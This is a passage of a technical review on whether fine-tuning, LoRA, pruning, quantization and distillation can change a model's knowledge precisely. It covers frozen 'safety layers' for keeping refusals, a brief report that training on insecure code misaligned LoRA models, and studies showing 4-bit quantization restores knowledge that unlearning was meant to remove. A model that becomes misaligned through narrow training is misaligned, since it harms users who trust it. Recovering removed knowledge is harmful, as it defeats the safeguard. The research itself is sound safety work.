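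The successes don't show that the frozen layers were special. Shen Li and others placed the safety layers of Llama 2 7B Chat at 6 to 14, whereas Zheng and colleagues kept refusals in the same model by freezing the bottom six layers. These sets hardly overlap, so if freezing either one works, part of the benefit probably comes from leaving training fewer ways to change the model. A control with the same number of randomly chosen layers, like the one Pang and colleagues ran, would help test this explanation.

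If refusals depended on a fixed set of weights, different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They used ten collections of prompts with each of four methods of finding these weights or neurons, including those of Wei, Shen Li and Zhao. For each method, they divided the number found with all ten collections by the number found with at least one, so identical results would score 1. Most scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72. After they excluded the parts that also mattered for ordinary requests, no score was above 0.37.

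This measure is strict. If ten lists each contained a random 95% of the same weights, only about 60% of those weights would appear in all ten. But the disagreement wasn't purely random. With the neuron method, nine lists based on one source of prompts agreed more with one another than with the tenth, which was based on a different source. The lists therefore depended on the prompts as well as the model.

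Li and colleagues reproduced the first step of the safety-layer method, which shows that the middle layers respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They couldn't reproduce the second step, which determines exactly which layers to freeze. They didn't test whether freezing works, and they present their results as a check on the methods' consistency, not as a refutation.

They also describe the closest earlier study, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*, by Ponkshe and others (2025). It looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety, but found that the directions in which safety training had moved the weights strengthened safe and useful behaviour equally. Harmful and harmless prompts also activated overlapping parts of the models' internal states. This makes sense because a model has to process the meaning of a request before it can identify it as harmful, and it uses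 the same processing to answer harmless requests.

Some recent work repairs the model after fine-tuning instead of freezing layers beforehand. *SLDR* (2026) selects a few layers that strongly affect refusals and adds an adapter that is active only under certain conditions. It distinguishes layers that increase refusals when strengthened from layers that reduce them. A method that freezes every "important" layer would overlook that some of these layers can make the model less safe.

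### Important parts can move

Any method that chooses what to freeze before training relies on an understanding of how the original model works. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly that understanding becomes outdated. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on small tasks, such as arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun, and repeatedly measured which weight matrices the answers depended on. This set of matrices changed considerably during training, even for a task the model could already do well. Attention matrices changed roles more than MLP matrices.

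They then located 800 important matrices before training and froze everything else. On arithmetic, this beat training the whole model but did no better than training 800 random matrices. Results were clearly better when they instead chose the matrices that had become important after an earlier, unrestricted training run. This isn't practical, because it requires fine-tuning the model twice, but it suggests that the original choice failed because different matrices became important during training.

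Chen and colleagues argue that locating parts in advance works better for factual knowledge because MLPs are steadier, but their own evidence is thin. When they removed biological knowledge, the model got 73.6% of the targeted questions wrong after they trained the located matrices and 71.6% after they trained random ones. Training the located matrices also preserved slightly more of the model's other abilities (45.7% against 44.1%). Guo and colleagues' edits to the fact-lookup stage are stronger evidence that location can matter for facts.

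*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), by three members of the same group, measures the shift. It compares the 50 parts of Mistral 7B that mattered most for a task before fine-tuning with the 50 that mattered most afterwards. On four small language tasks, the two lists shared only 9 to 13 entries. This held both for whole matrices and for individual weights, which the paper calls neurons.

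To address this, they predict the later list. They train the model briefly, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the usual learning rate, to find which way the weights start to move, and then extrapolate. The predicted lists shared 14 to 18 entries with the true ones, so they still missed most of the important parts, but the method worked well for learning new tasks. The table gives the accuracy on arithmetic when only the top 20% of weights could change.

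| Weights trained | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| All | 15.7 |
| Random | 43.8 |
| Important before training | 55.8 |
| Important after the brief training | 87.2 |
| Predicted to become important | 98.8 |

The score for training all weights is close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven options, so that run probably failed for some other reason, such as poor settings. Comparing the other rows is more informative, but they measure how well the model learned the new task and show little about what it forgot.

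These findings matter more for choosing what to train than for choosing what to protect. An engineer can't tell in advance which parts of the model a new skill will use, but can measure which parts an existing skill uses. However, after training, the model may perform the existing skill in another way, or stop performing it even though the parts it used are still frozen.

### Selection or restraint

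Freezing layers mostly restrains change, and it gives only coarse control over what the model keeps. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of layers clearly affected how much common sense some models kept, but in another model almost any smaller set of layers would have been enough. Wei and colleagues' results show that freezing also restrains change only loosely. The unfrozen weights can change as much as the training loss requires, so freezing doesn't limit how far the answers can move.

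Freezing is a promising way to protect what a recent round of training added, because the engineer has a record of what changed. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, alternate between reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning. After each RL phase, they freeze the groups of weights that moved most, and they release them when RL resumes. They had found that RL's changes are easier to damage than those from supervised fine-tuning. Undoing a random half of RL's changes lowered a model's average score on reasoning tests from 35.5 to 29.9, whereas undoing half the changes from supervised fine-tuning lowered it only from 29.3 to 28.4.

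The Halden engineer could similarly freeze the weights that changed most when the model learned about Tomas Reyes before training it on customer-service conversations. This might help the update last, although the frozen weights could still receive different inputs. It would not protect what the model knows about Orrin Mills during the original update. Questions about the two companies pass through all the same layers, so choosing which layers to train cannot confine the update to one company. The engineer can choose layers where the two questions overlap less, but finding them requires measuring the effect on answers about Orrin Mills.

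## Does training fewer parameters make changes more precise?

LoRA, the most common way to train fewer parameters, sometimes reduces forgetting, but the number of trained parameters poorly predicts how many answers change.

For a single weight matrix, LoRA's formula is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen original matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The matrix $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The engineer chooses the rank $r$, which is usually small, and the constant $\alpha$, which scales the addition. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the product $BA$ is zero and the model behaves as before.

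A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 numbers each, so fine-tuning trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% as many.

### Small adapters, wide effects

Each entry of $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products and is almost never exactly zero, so the adapter generally changes all 16.8 million entries of the matrix.

The rank limits the number of directions in which the adapter can act. $A$ condenses the 4,096 numbers of an input into 16, and $B$ expands those 16 into a change in the output. The adapter leaves the output unchanged only if the input is at right angles to all 16 rows of $A$. Many possible inputs are, but nothing in the training loss keeps the question about the river in Norway among them.

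A low rank doesn't rule out interference either. In the two-weight store, the plain training step added $(3, 0)$ and made the Orrin answer wrong, while adding $(3, -2.25)$ would have kept it right. Both updates have rank one, the lowest possible. One step on one fact in a full-sized layer also adds a rank-one update, $\eta \, e \, k_1^\top$, however many weights it changes.

LoRA can even increase the side effect, depending on the random numbers in $A$. Suppose $A$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and training changes only $B$, which here is a single number $b$, with $\alpha/r$ set to 1. The Halden answer rises by $0.8b$, so $b$ must be 3.75 to raise it by 3. The update is then $(3, 2.25)$, which moves the Orrin answer by 3.6, twice as much as full fine-tuning did. If $A$ is $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead, the same $b$ gives $(3, -2.25)$, the update that leaves the Orrin answer unchanged.

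In a real model with adapters on hundreds of matrices, such accidents should largely average out. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a defence of the method by an AI company, cites research finding that, with adapters in every layer, the gradients of different examples overlap about as much as in full fine-tuning. The essay offers this as a possible reason why LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. By the overlap rule, LoRA should also interfere with other answers about as much as full fine-tuning does, at least early in training.

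### Learning less and forgetting less

LoRA's reputation for preserving old abilities comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics, using either question-and-answer pairs or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They measured forgetting by averaging the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science. The table compares some of these averages after training. A higher average means less forgetting.

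| Training data | LoRA rank | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, questions and answers | 64 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Code, raw text | 256 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 256 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 256 | 61.6 | 61.3 |

LoRA clearly forgot less after training on code. On mathematics, the rank-256 adapters forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning.

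The adapters that forgot least had often learned less too. After four passes through the code questions, LoRA solved 35.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less. LoRA did best at rank 256, where it matched full fine-tuning on the code questions (49.8%) and still forgot less. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off.

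Biderman and colleagues used the learning rate at which each method learned the new task best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared the methods across a range of learning rates and at several points during training. With Llama 2 7B and the same mathematics questions, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much as a given LoRA model and forgotten less. They reproduced the older result when they kept only the best learning rate for the new task. Lowering the learning rate can make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too.

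This advantage depended on fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining. Liu and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-weight model only on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning did better. Their experiments with the much smaller GPT-2 did include code, and full fine-tuning generally did better there too. In those experiments, higher LoRA ranks usually gave a better trade-off, the opposite of what we would expect if training fewer parameters made changes more precise.

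Training settings can matter as much as the method. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the new-task score by about 1 point but kept scores on earlier abilities 9.3 points higher. That 9.3-point difference is about as large as the biggest gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the table, although the tests were different.

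### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also changes weight matrices in a characteristic way, which Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, linked to forgetting. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how far an input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ are called singular vectors, and those with the largest strengths have the most influence on what the matrix does.

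Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all those of the original. They call a vector $y$ from the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original vectors $x_i$:

$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

They tried many values of the threshold $\varepsilon$ for this cosine similarity. An intruder is a mixture of many of the original vectors, not a direction that the old matrix lacked, since those vectors already span the whole space. A vector spread evenly over 4,096 original directions has a cosine of 1/64 with each. Such a mixture responds a little to inputs along any of them, so it could affect many unrelated answers.

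They examined the Llama 2 models from Biderman and colleagues and RoBERTa, a smaller model they had trained on six text-classification tasks. LoRA produced many intruders, whereas full fine-tuning produced almost none. In Llama 2, LoRA produced many at ranks up to at least 256, but a mathematics model trained at rank 2,048 had none.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and reduced its strength without further training. Multiplying the strength by $\lambda$ gives

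$$W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^\top$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change from fine-tuning. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics lost only 0.1% of its accuracy on the new task, while its forgetting fell by a third. A RoBERTa model recovered about as much at $\lambda = 0.7$ with no loss of accuracy. When they weakened original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

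The control makes this good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. But most of the forgetting in these two examples remained, and full fine-tuning causes forgetting with hardly any intruders, so intruders can't explain forgetting in general.

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in this study too, even when both had learned the new task equally well. Shuttleworth and colleagues identified settings that weaken or reverse this advantage:

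- At high learning rates, RoBERTa models trained with LoRA had many intruders and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Across the learning rates they tried, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97. It was 0.59 in the Llama 2 models.
- With $\alpha$ fixed at 8 instead of twice the rank, LoRA reached the same accuracy on the new task but forgot much more.
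- When RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. They merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, so the intruders accumulated.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. The LoRA model must therefore have learned the tasks much less well initially, so it had less to forget.

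For the Halden engineer, performance over a sequence of updates matters more than performance on a single task, because news about companies keeps arriving. Merging a new adapter into the weights every week would follow the procedure that did worst in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment. They suggest keeping many separate adapters instead, but the system would then need a way to choose one for each question.

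### How many facts fit in an adapter

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the Halden case. The researchers trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to teach it between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know. They then retested the model on all 21,036 questions in their collection, asking each one with ten different sets of worked examples. Before training, the model had answered 2,732 of the questions correctly all ten times.

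The adapters learned 98–100% of the facts, even when there were 3,000. The table shows the side effects of training on the smaller sets. A "lost" fact is one that the model always answered correctly before training and never afterwards.

| New facts taught | Well-known facts lost (of 2,732) | Questions the model declined to answer (of 21,036) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,189 |
| 1 | 5 | 758 |
| 10 | 409 | 0 |
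| 50 | 392 | 0 |
| 100 | 314 | 1 |

Training on a single fact is the most relevant comparison for Halden. It displaced almost none of the well-known facts, but the model stopped giving "don't know" responses to about three quarters of the questions it had previously declined. A locality test using only known facts would miss this change.

Pletenev and colleagues found that training the model on ten new facts did more damage than training it on a hundred. With ten, the model began to repeat itself. The number of different answers it gave fell from 48,136 to 22,804, and in the runs with ten new facts it answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. The model repeated itself much less when trained on larger sets, which had more varied answers. The damage therefore depends on which facts the engineer trains together as well as how many.

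With 3,000 new facts in the training set, adding one known fact per new fact slightly reduced the losses, but adding ten slowed learning so much that the adapter picked up only 48% of the new facts. Adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases per new fact also lowered the model's MMLU score.

Pletenev and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would have done more or less damage. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on a Qwen2.5 model taught official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered the average score on unrelated tests by 1.9 points with training texts from one generator model and by 4.7 points with texts from four. LoRA caused more forgetting and taught the guidelines less well. Its largest losses were in instruction following, at 11.1 and 14.1 points.

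### Adding protection to LoRA

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary LoRA has no mechanism to keep its changes from affecting old knowledge. The paper's method, LaLoRA, first uses a few examples of old abilities to estimate how sensitive the model's outputs are to each number in the adapter. During training, it penalises changes to the sensitive ones. Elastic weight consolidation uses the same idea, but LaLoRA applies it only to the adapter and so needs much less computing power.

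The experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy on three tests of earlier abilities and the accuracy on the new task. The first LaLoRA row uses a setting that favours retaining earlier abilities, and the second uses one that favours learning the new task.

| Method | Earlier abilities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
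| LaLoRA, for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty on every adapter weight, for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

LaLoRA preserved 4 more points of earlier ability than plain LoRA while learning mathematics almost as well. Knowing which weights matter may have contributed little when Sliwa and colleagues used settings that favour learning, since an equal penalty on every weight did nearly as well. It helped more when they used settings that favour retention. An equal penalty then kept the score on the old tests at 65.7%, but accuracy in mathematics fell to 18.4%.

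LaLoRA's sensitivity estimates came from examples of the same three kinds of test that measured forgetting, so they targeted the abilities being tested. Estimates from only one kind, such as the pronoun puzzles in WinoGrande, still reduced forgetting on the other two. But all three test broad reasoning, and protecting the answer about Orrin Mills would probably require examples much closer to it.

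### The same number of parameters, different side effects

If the number of trained parameters determined the side effects, methods with equally large adapters should cause about the same amount of forgetting. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a test by comparing full fine-tuning and ten parameter-efficient methods for training Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics or medicine. Its general score averages tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points.

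| Method | Trained parameters | Mathematics | General score | Medicine | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.2 | −7.8 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 million | +9.6 | −12.1 | +1.5 | −12.1 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +5.2 | −3.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +9.2 | −22.2 | −20.2 | −28.9 |
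| VeRA | 1.4 million | +4.1 | +0.3 | −17.9 | 0.0 |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | 17.6 million | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |

At rank 8, LoRA, KeepLoRA and PiSSA trained the same number of parameters, but the loss in general ability after mathematics training ranged from 3.2 to 22.2 points. Rank-16 LoRA trained 0.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but caused about as much forgetting and less learning. Rank-8 LoRA lowered Llama 3.2 3B's mathematics score by almost 4 points and its general score by 16.5, and did worse than full fine-tuning on both.

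KeepLoRA avoids changing the original matrix along its strongest directions, whereas PiSSA starts with those directions. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies the original matrix by a trainable rotation, which leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged. Huang and colleagues think this preserved structure explains why OFT had the best trade-off.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that ranking. PEFT-Arena used one learning rate for all the parameter-efficient methods in supervised fine-tuning and ran each configuration once. Li and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each of six methods and ran each three times. In their tests, plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, and OFT had no consistent advantage. After Llama 3.1 8B learned to code, its loss on general text had risen by 0.011 with LoRA,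 0.025 with OFT and 0.043 with PiSSA. They didn't include full fine-tuning, so the result supports choosing LoRA among adapters but doesn't show that adapters are more precise than full fine-tuning.

Both groups found that training with PiSSA often caused a lot of forgetting, although it had preserved common sense well in Pang and colleagues' tests. Such contradictions are unsurprising given how researchers usually compare these methods. Of 64 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, only seven clearly documented trying at least three learning rates for each method and using separate data to choose among them.

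Li and colleagues also tried to reverse the forgetting without losing the new skill. In models trained on mathematics, they restored the original versions of each matrix's strongest singular vectors and kept the other changes. This reduced forgetting with all six methods. With LoRA, the mathematics score fell by only 1 point in Qwen2.5 7B but by 27 points in Llama 3.1 8B, because much of the Llama model's new skill depended on the same directions as the forgetting.

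Weakening the whole change can work better. Huang and colleagues reduced the strength of the OFT update to 40% after mathematics training. The general score rose from 44.4 to 47.5, slightly above the original model's, and the mathematics score rose from 46.9 to 48.1. They found that supervised fine-tuning often changes the model more than it needs to, and that stopping training early doesn't give the same result. An engineer can weaken a LoRA change by multiplying $BA$ by a number below one, or a full fine-tuning change by moving every weight part of the way back to its original value.

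The kind of training mattered more than the number of parameters trained. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved Qwen2.5 7B by 11.6 points with LoRA and 12.3 with full fine-tuning, and slightly raised its general score in both cases.

### The case for LoRA

Thinking Machines found strong evidence that LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning. It compared the two on Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512, with a range of learning rates for each. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning if it had adapters in all layers, especially the MLPs, and enough capacity for the data. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A LoRA training pass took slightly more than two thirds as much computation, and one server can hold many adapters for the same base model.

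This answers the complaint that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, at least for datasets of ordinary size. But Thinking Machines measured how well the models learned, not what they forgot. If LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning, one reason for expecting it to forget less no longer applies.

LoRA may still be the better choice for an engineer who can't afford full fine-tuning or wants to be able to switch a change off. The single-task results suggest that it often preserves more when both methods use typical settings. But it doesn't reliably confine what the model learns to the training task. Drake and Eberstadt found that training on insecure code misaligned their LoRA models far more than their fully fine-tuned ones.

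Even the smallest ordinary adapter is far too large to make the Halden update precise by leaving room for only the new fact. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. A Thinking Machines essay used this number to argue that rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information in one of its experiments. The essay also cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give this adapter room for about 6 million bits. If the model initially gives the name Tomas Reyes a probability of one in a billion, learning it takes about 30 bits. The rest of the adapter's capacity can change answers about Orrin Mills, the river in Norway or anything else the training loss doesn't measure.

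## Does shrinking a model control what it keeps?

A smaller model has room for fewer facts, but the usual ways of shrinking a model don't let an engineer choose which facts it loses. Companies shrink models mainly to make them cheaper to run. They use three methods:

- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole parts, such as neurons or layers.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits.
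- Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller.

None of these can teach a model that Tomas Reyes runs Halden Foods. At best, shrinking could control which old knowledge survives.

### What each method preserves

The simplest form of pruning removes the smallest weights. A popular method called Wanda instead runs the model on a sample of text, multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the input that reaches it, and removes the weights with the lowest products.

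Suppose a store has three weights, 4, 3 and 1, and each question draws on only one of them. Of 1,000 questions in the reference text, 600 draw on the first weight, 399 on the second, and one, about the founder of Orrin Mills, on the third. Removing the third weight changes the Orrin answer from 1 to 0 and doesn't affect the other 999. The average squared error is only 0.001, compared with 3.6 for removing the second weight and 9.6 for the first. Pruning therefore removes the third weight and loses the rare fact.

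The fact could be lost even if its weight were large. If the third weight were 10, removing it would cause an average squared error of 0.1, still far less than removing either of the others. Wanda would remove it too, even though it would be the largest weight in the store.

Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. In its basic form, with $N$ bits per weight, the spacing $\Delta$ depends on the largest weight in the group:

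$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 0.08, the spacing between storable values is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.023 rounds to 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.023125 at 8 bits. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use reference text to reduce rounding errors.

Distillation usually minimises the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the training text. A fact that appears once in a billion tokens hardly affects this average.

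None of these objectives specifies which facts to keep or drop, but an engineer can influence some of them through the reference text. In *UniComp*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) replaced the general web text that pruning methods normally use with mathematics and science questions. Llama 3.1 8B pruned this way solved 55% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 36.9% when pruned with web text, and its scores on knowledge tests were about the same. The change made no significant difference to quantized models. Reference text can help preserve a broad ability, but using it to protect every fact worth keeping would require text about all of them.

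### How much a model can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts fit in a model by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so they could count the information exactly. A birthday was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to record. The birth city, university, subject and employer together took about another 31 bits, and the name took a few more.

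With enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of nearly four million of these people. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data. The two figures needn't agree, since memorising a random sequence is a different task from storing a fact so that the model can use it to answer questions.

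A model's capacity limits how much it can know in total. If a model is full and an engineer removes half its parameters, it must lose some facts, but the limit doesn't determine which ones. A model with spare capacity might not have to lose any. Storing each weight with fewer bits doesn't always reduce capacity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding weights to 8 bits lost no knowledge, even in full models. Going from 8 bits to 4 halved the memory but cut capacity by about two thirds, to 0.7 bits per parameter.

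How much a model stores also depends on how often each fact appears in training. The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times, and half as much when it appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

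These results suggest that rare facts are the most fragile, but the evidence from real models is mixed.

### What models lose

Early studies found that compression could do damage that overall scores didn't show. Hooker and others reported in 2019 that pruned and quantized image classifiers were about as accurate as the originals but differed considerably on a narrow set of underrepresented examples, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026). *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) tested language models of the time, including BERT and Vicuna. Removing 10–30% of the weights did little harm, but knowledge declined rapidly once more than half were gone. Jin and others also reported in 2023 that shrinking a language model impairs its recall of facts before it impairs its use of information in the prompt.

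More recent models tolerate moderate quantization well. The table shows some of von Rad and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B. Pruning removed half of the weights. The two Minitron models have about half the original's parameters. Their developers cut down the original, then distilled the full model into the smaller one.

| Version | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFBench) |
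|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 28.3 |
| 8-bit, SmoothQuant | 58.8 | 73.1 | 27.3 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 61.2 | 73.3 | 28.3 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 61.4 | 71.6 | 25.3 |
| Pruned, SparseGPT | 48.3 | 36.9 | 25.0 |
| Pruned, Wanda | 40.6 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Distilled, narrower layers | 58.0 | 51.6 | 12.7 |
| Distilled, fewer layers | 60.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while reasoning deteriorates, which seems to contradict Jin's result. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. The model pruned with Wanda kept 66% of the original model's score but only 43% of the original's margin over guessing. Recognising the right answer in a list is also easier than producing it. Von Rad and colleagues add that developers routinely check compression methods on tests like MMLU, so the methods may have become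 good at preserving these scores in particular.

*ACE-Compression* (2026) also reports that exam knowledge is fairly stable under quantization but clearly declines when a method removes weights.

Questions without answer options reveal more damage. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 pruning and quantization methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using questions about people, places and works from Wikidata. Even mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or removing 5% of the layers, made 22–35% of previously correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have gained nearly as many right answers as they lost. The models could probably only just recall some of the lost facts before compression. But the compressed models were often fairly confident in their new wrong answers, with a median confidence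 of about 0.4 to 0.6.

Removing 5% of one model's layers eliminated a larger share of its correct answers about more popular subjects (38–40%) than about the least popular ones (19%). The model was still most accurate on popular subjects. The losses may differ because a model gets few obscure questions right, and those few include answers it can guess from the question. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

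Singh and colleagues found the opposite for rare words. They asked compressed models to define 429 words such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite", and separately to use each word in a sentence. At about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions it had got right, but could usually still put the word in a sentence. One model that had correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song could no longer define the word after quantization, but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". All eight small models lost more rare words than common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

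Model size mattered more than anything else they measured. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 67% of its definitions, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost only 4%. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues, who tested only larger models, saw no special harm to rare facts. The two studies also define rarity differently, one by how often a word appears in text and the other by how often people look up a subject.

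Perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, would have missed much of this. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. Perplexity rose by almost the same amount in two of the quantized models, 45% and 48%, but the first lost 4% of its definitions and the second lost 44%. Even two quantized versions of the same model from different providers gave different results. An engineer who needs the compressed model to know who founded Orrin Mills has to test it on that question.

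### Rounding can undo a change

Quantization sometimes brings back knowledge that engineers deliberately removed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six unlearning methods to models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter books. Four of the methods added a loss term to protect other knowledge. With these four, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

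The table shows how closely the models could continue passages from the books. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a version of this that limits how much the model changes. The protective term either trains the model on material to keep or penalises KL divergence from the original model on that material.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
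|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, training on material to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on material to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last row is a control. Quantization didn't help a model that had never trained on the books, so the higher scores in the other rows must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

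This happens because unlearning methods use very small learning rates to avoid damaging the rest of the model. In the rounding example, every weight between 0.015 and 0.025 becomes 0.02 at 4 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.023 to 0.0228, it still rounds to 0.02. For weights spread evenly, the share that round to a different value is the size of the change divided by the spacing between rounded values. A change of 0.0002 would change only 2% of the rounded weights at 4 bits, but 32% at 8 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

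Larger weight changes survive rounding but can do more harm. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. When they combined this with NPO and training on material to keep, the model's score on the book passages stayed at zero after 4-bit quantization. But even before quantization, it scored 46.1 on related material it was supposed to keep, compared with 57.0 for the ordinary version. When they used gradient ascent instead, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

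Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, used LoRA for the same purpose because it tolerates higher learning rates. They merged the adapter into the weights before quantizing. With one method, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on material it was meant to keep, compared with 50.2 after full fine-tuning. They had searched specifically for LoRA settings that would survive quantization, which favours LoRA in this comparison.

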